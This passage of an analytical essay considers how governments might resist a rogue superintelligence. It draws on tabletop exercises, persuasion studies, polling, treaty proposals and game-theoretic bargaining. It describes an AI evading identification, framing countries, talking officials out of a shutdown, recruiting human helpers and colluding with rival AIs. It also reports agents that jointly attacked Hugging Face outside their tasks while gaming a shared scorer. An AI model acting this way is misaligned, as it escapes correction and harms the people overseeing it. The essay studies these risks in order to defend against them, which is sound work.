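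The exercise shows how much would depend on identifying a rogue AI, but not how hard that would be, because RAND withheld the culprit's identity in the first half and revealed it in the second. A superintelligence might keep itself from being identified, or plant evidence against a country that its victims already distrusted, much as the AIs in *AI 2027* play America and China off against each other.

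Confusion about the culprit would matter less if governments had prepared measures that made sense whoever was responsible. The players named several, including protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. These would gain time, though probably not enough to defeat an AI that had already spread.

Even a government that knew the source of an attack might hesitate to act. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals exploit a fictional AI whose developer the state has publicly backed and funded. Players found it hard to say when a growing number of attacks had become a national crisis. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it. A government that had entrusted its economy and army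 to a superintelligence would have to admit a far more embarrassing mistake.

### Open and hidden persuasion

A superintelligence could also try to talk people out of resisting, or turn them against one another. Today's AIs are better at changing minds in writing than the best human persuaders anyone has tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AIs moved it 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate their own money to Save the Children.

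The AIs' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AIs produced 294 words almost instantly. Two four-hour coaching sessions, in which the debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, did not help them significantly. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, the coached debaters matched it.

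Hidden persuasion is much harder than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot given to one group argued against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, though a finer measure detected a very small effect. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved support by 21 points.

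The chatbot brought up basic income, the subject of its hidden arguments, in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged users to talk about economics, 40% of the people it was trying to influence never came across the subject. When basic income did come up, the chatbot gave it a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. Some users noticed, and on average they rated the chatbot as more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it.

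This is reassuring about one danger, that an AI might quietly change what a whole population thinks. It may understate what a superintelligence could do, because the instructions were restrained and nobody had trained the chatbot for the task. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which they expected opinions to be easy to change.

But a superintelligence might not need to persuade the public, or to hide that it was arguing. Officials who rely on an AI for advice would ask it directly whether its rivals were dangerous or whether they should switch it off. Imagine a committee of ten in which six members want a shutdown, and suppose that one open conversation with the AI has a 21% chance of changing each of those six minds. The chance that the majority disappears is

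1 − 0.79⁶ ≈ 76%.

If hidden hints had a 1% chance of working on each member, it would be about 6%. Officials would probably be harder to persuade on a matter of survival than volunteers discussing basic income. They could also protect themselves by insisting on short written answers and by hearing the case against the AI from someone else, unlike the people in both experiments, who heard only one side.

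These results are only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving money to a children's charity or changing one's mind about a policy does not test that well.

### From worry to action

Many people are already worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an American survey in which eight in ten said the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. People in both parties share the concern, so a politician who wanted to restrain AI would have supporters.

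However, people can tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up. Most people in the same survey also called economic growth highly important, and a broad shutdown would damage it badly. The survey also covers only the United States, whose president has opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. That objection would still apply in a crisis if Americans doubted that China would shut down its own AIs.

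Governments had promised one another very little by the end of November 2026. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts might have helped in July. But the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

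Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global AI framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will pursue this agreement when it leads the G20 in 2027. Neither proposal obliged any country to switch anything off.

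Without such an obligation, each country has to guess what the others will do. Suppose a shutdown works only if all five countries with most of the world's AI computers take part. Each loses 10 by taking part and gains 50 if the shutdown defeats a rogue AI. If all five are certain that the threat is real, a country should take part if it sees more than a 20% chance that the other four will, which requires each of them to be about 67% likely to join (0.67⁴ ≈ 0.2). If the country thinks there is only a 25% chance that the threat is real, its expected gain from a successful shutdown falls to 12.5. It should then take part only if it is more than 80% sure that the other four will, which requires each of them to be about 95% likely to join.

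Doubt about the threat therefore makes trust between countries much more important. An AI might prevent a shutdown just by keeping each government unsure of the danger and a little suspicious of the others. A treaty that governments had negotiated and rehearsed in advance would make this harder, because each government could see the others' preparations.

### People who would side with the AI

Some people would probably help a superintelligence even if everybody knew what it was, and they could do so without wanting humanity to lose. It could pay them well, or it might cure a helper's dying child. Others might prefer it to their present rulers, or believe that AIs deserve power. People who thought it was bound to win might join early in the hope of better treatment.

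A superintelligence would also gain allies from existing conflicts. When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had roughly a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Probably few of these allies foresaw three centuries of Spanish rule. A country losing a war might likewise accept a superintelligence's help. Its leaders could even be right that they would be worse off without it, at least for the next few years.

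An AI would not need many such people. Even one person in a thousand would be eight million people worldwide, and they could do disproportionate harm by warning the AI of plans against it or keeping its computers running during a shutdown. Governments could reduce their number by offering amnesty and protection to those who changed sides, but the AI might be able to offer more.

### Whether rival AIs would help

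The behaviour of the agents at OpenAI suggests that people may not be able to count on one superintelligence to expose or fight another, even if several companies and countries have superintelligences with different goals. The agents had separate tasks and no instructions to work together, yet some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% soon joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

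The agents were not real rivals, though. About 95% were copies of one model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another from the same company. They were all trying to outwit the same scorer, so they lost little by sharing what they found. OpenAI thinks they learned to share from training that taught agents to work together on tasks. AIs with different goals, built by competing companies, would have much less reason to trust one another.

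Whether such an AI would betray a plot depends on what each side can offer it. Say that a plot against humanity has a 70% chance of success, that two AIs would split the world equally, and that each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other would keep the bargain. Joining is then worth

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21,

or 21% of the world's resources. If people offer an informer 10% and it is 90% sure that they will pay, informing is worth only 9%, so it joins the plot. With ten equal plotters and the same odds, each can expect only about 4% (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6), and informing becomes the better choice. A larger number of independent AIs would therefore make people safer from a conspiracy, provided that people could make a promise that a superintelligence believed.

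The AIs might find ways to make their promises to each other more believable, such as building a successor together, as the two in *AI 2027* do. An AI far ahead of the others would not need to bargain with them. People would also have to judge whether an AI informing on another was telling the truth, since it could invent a plot to get a competitor shut down. They could safely rely on the informer only if it gave them evidence they could check, such as the location of a hidden data centre. An AI that helped people defeat its rival would then be the most powerful one left, and its goals might be no closer to theirs than the rival's were.
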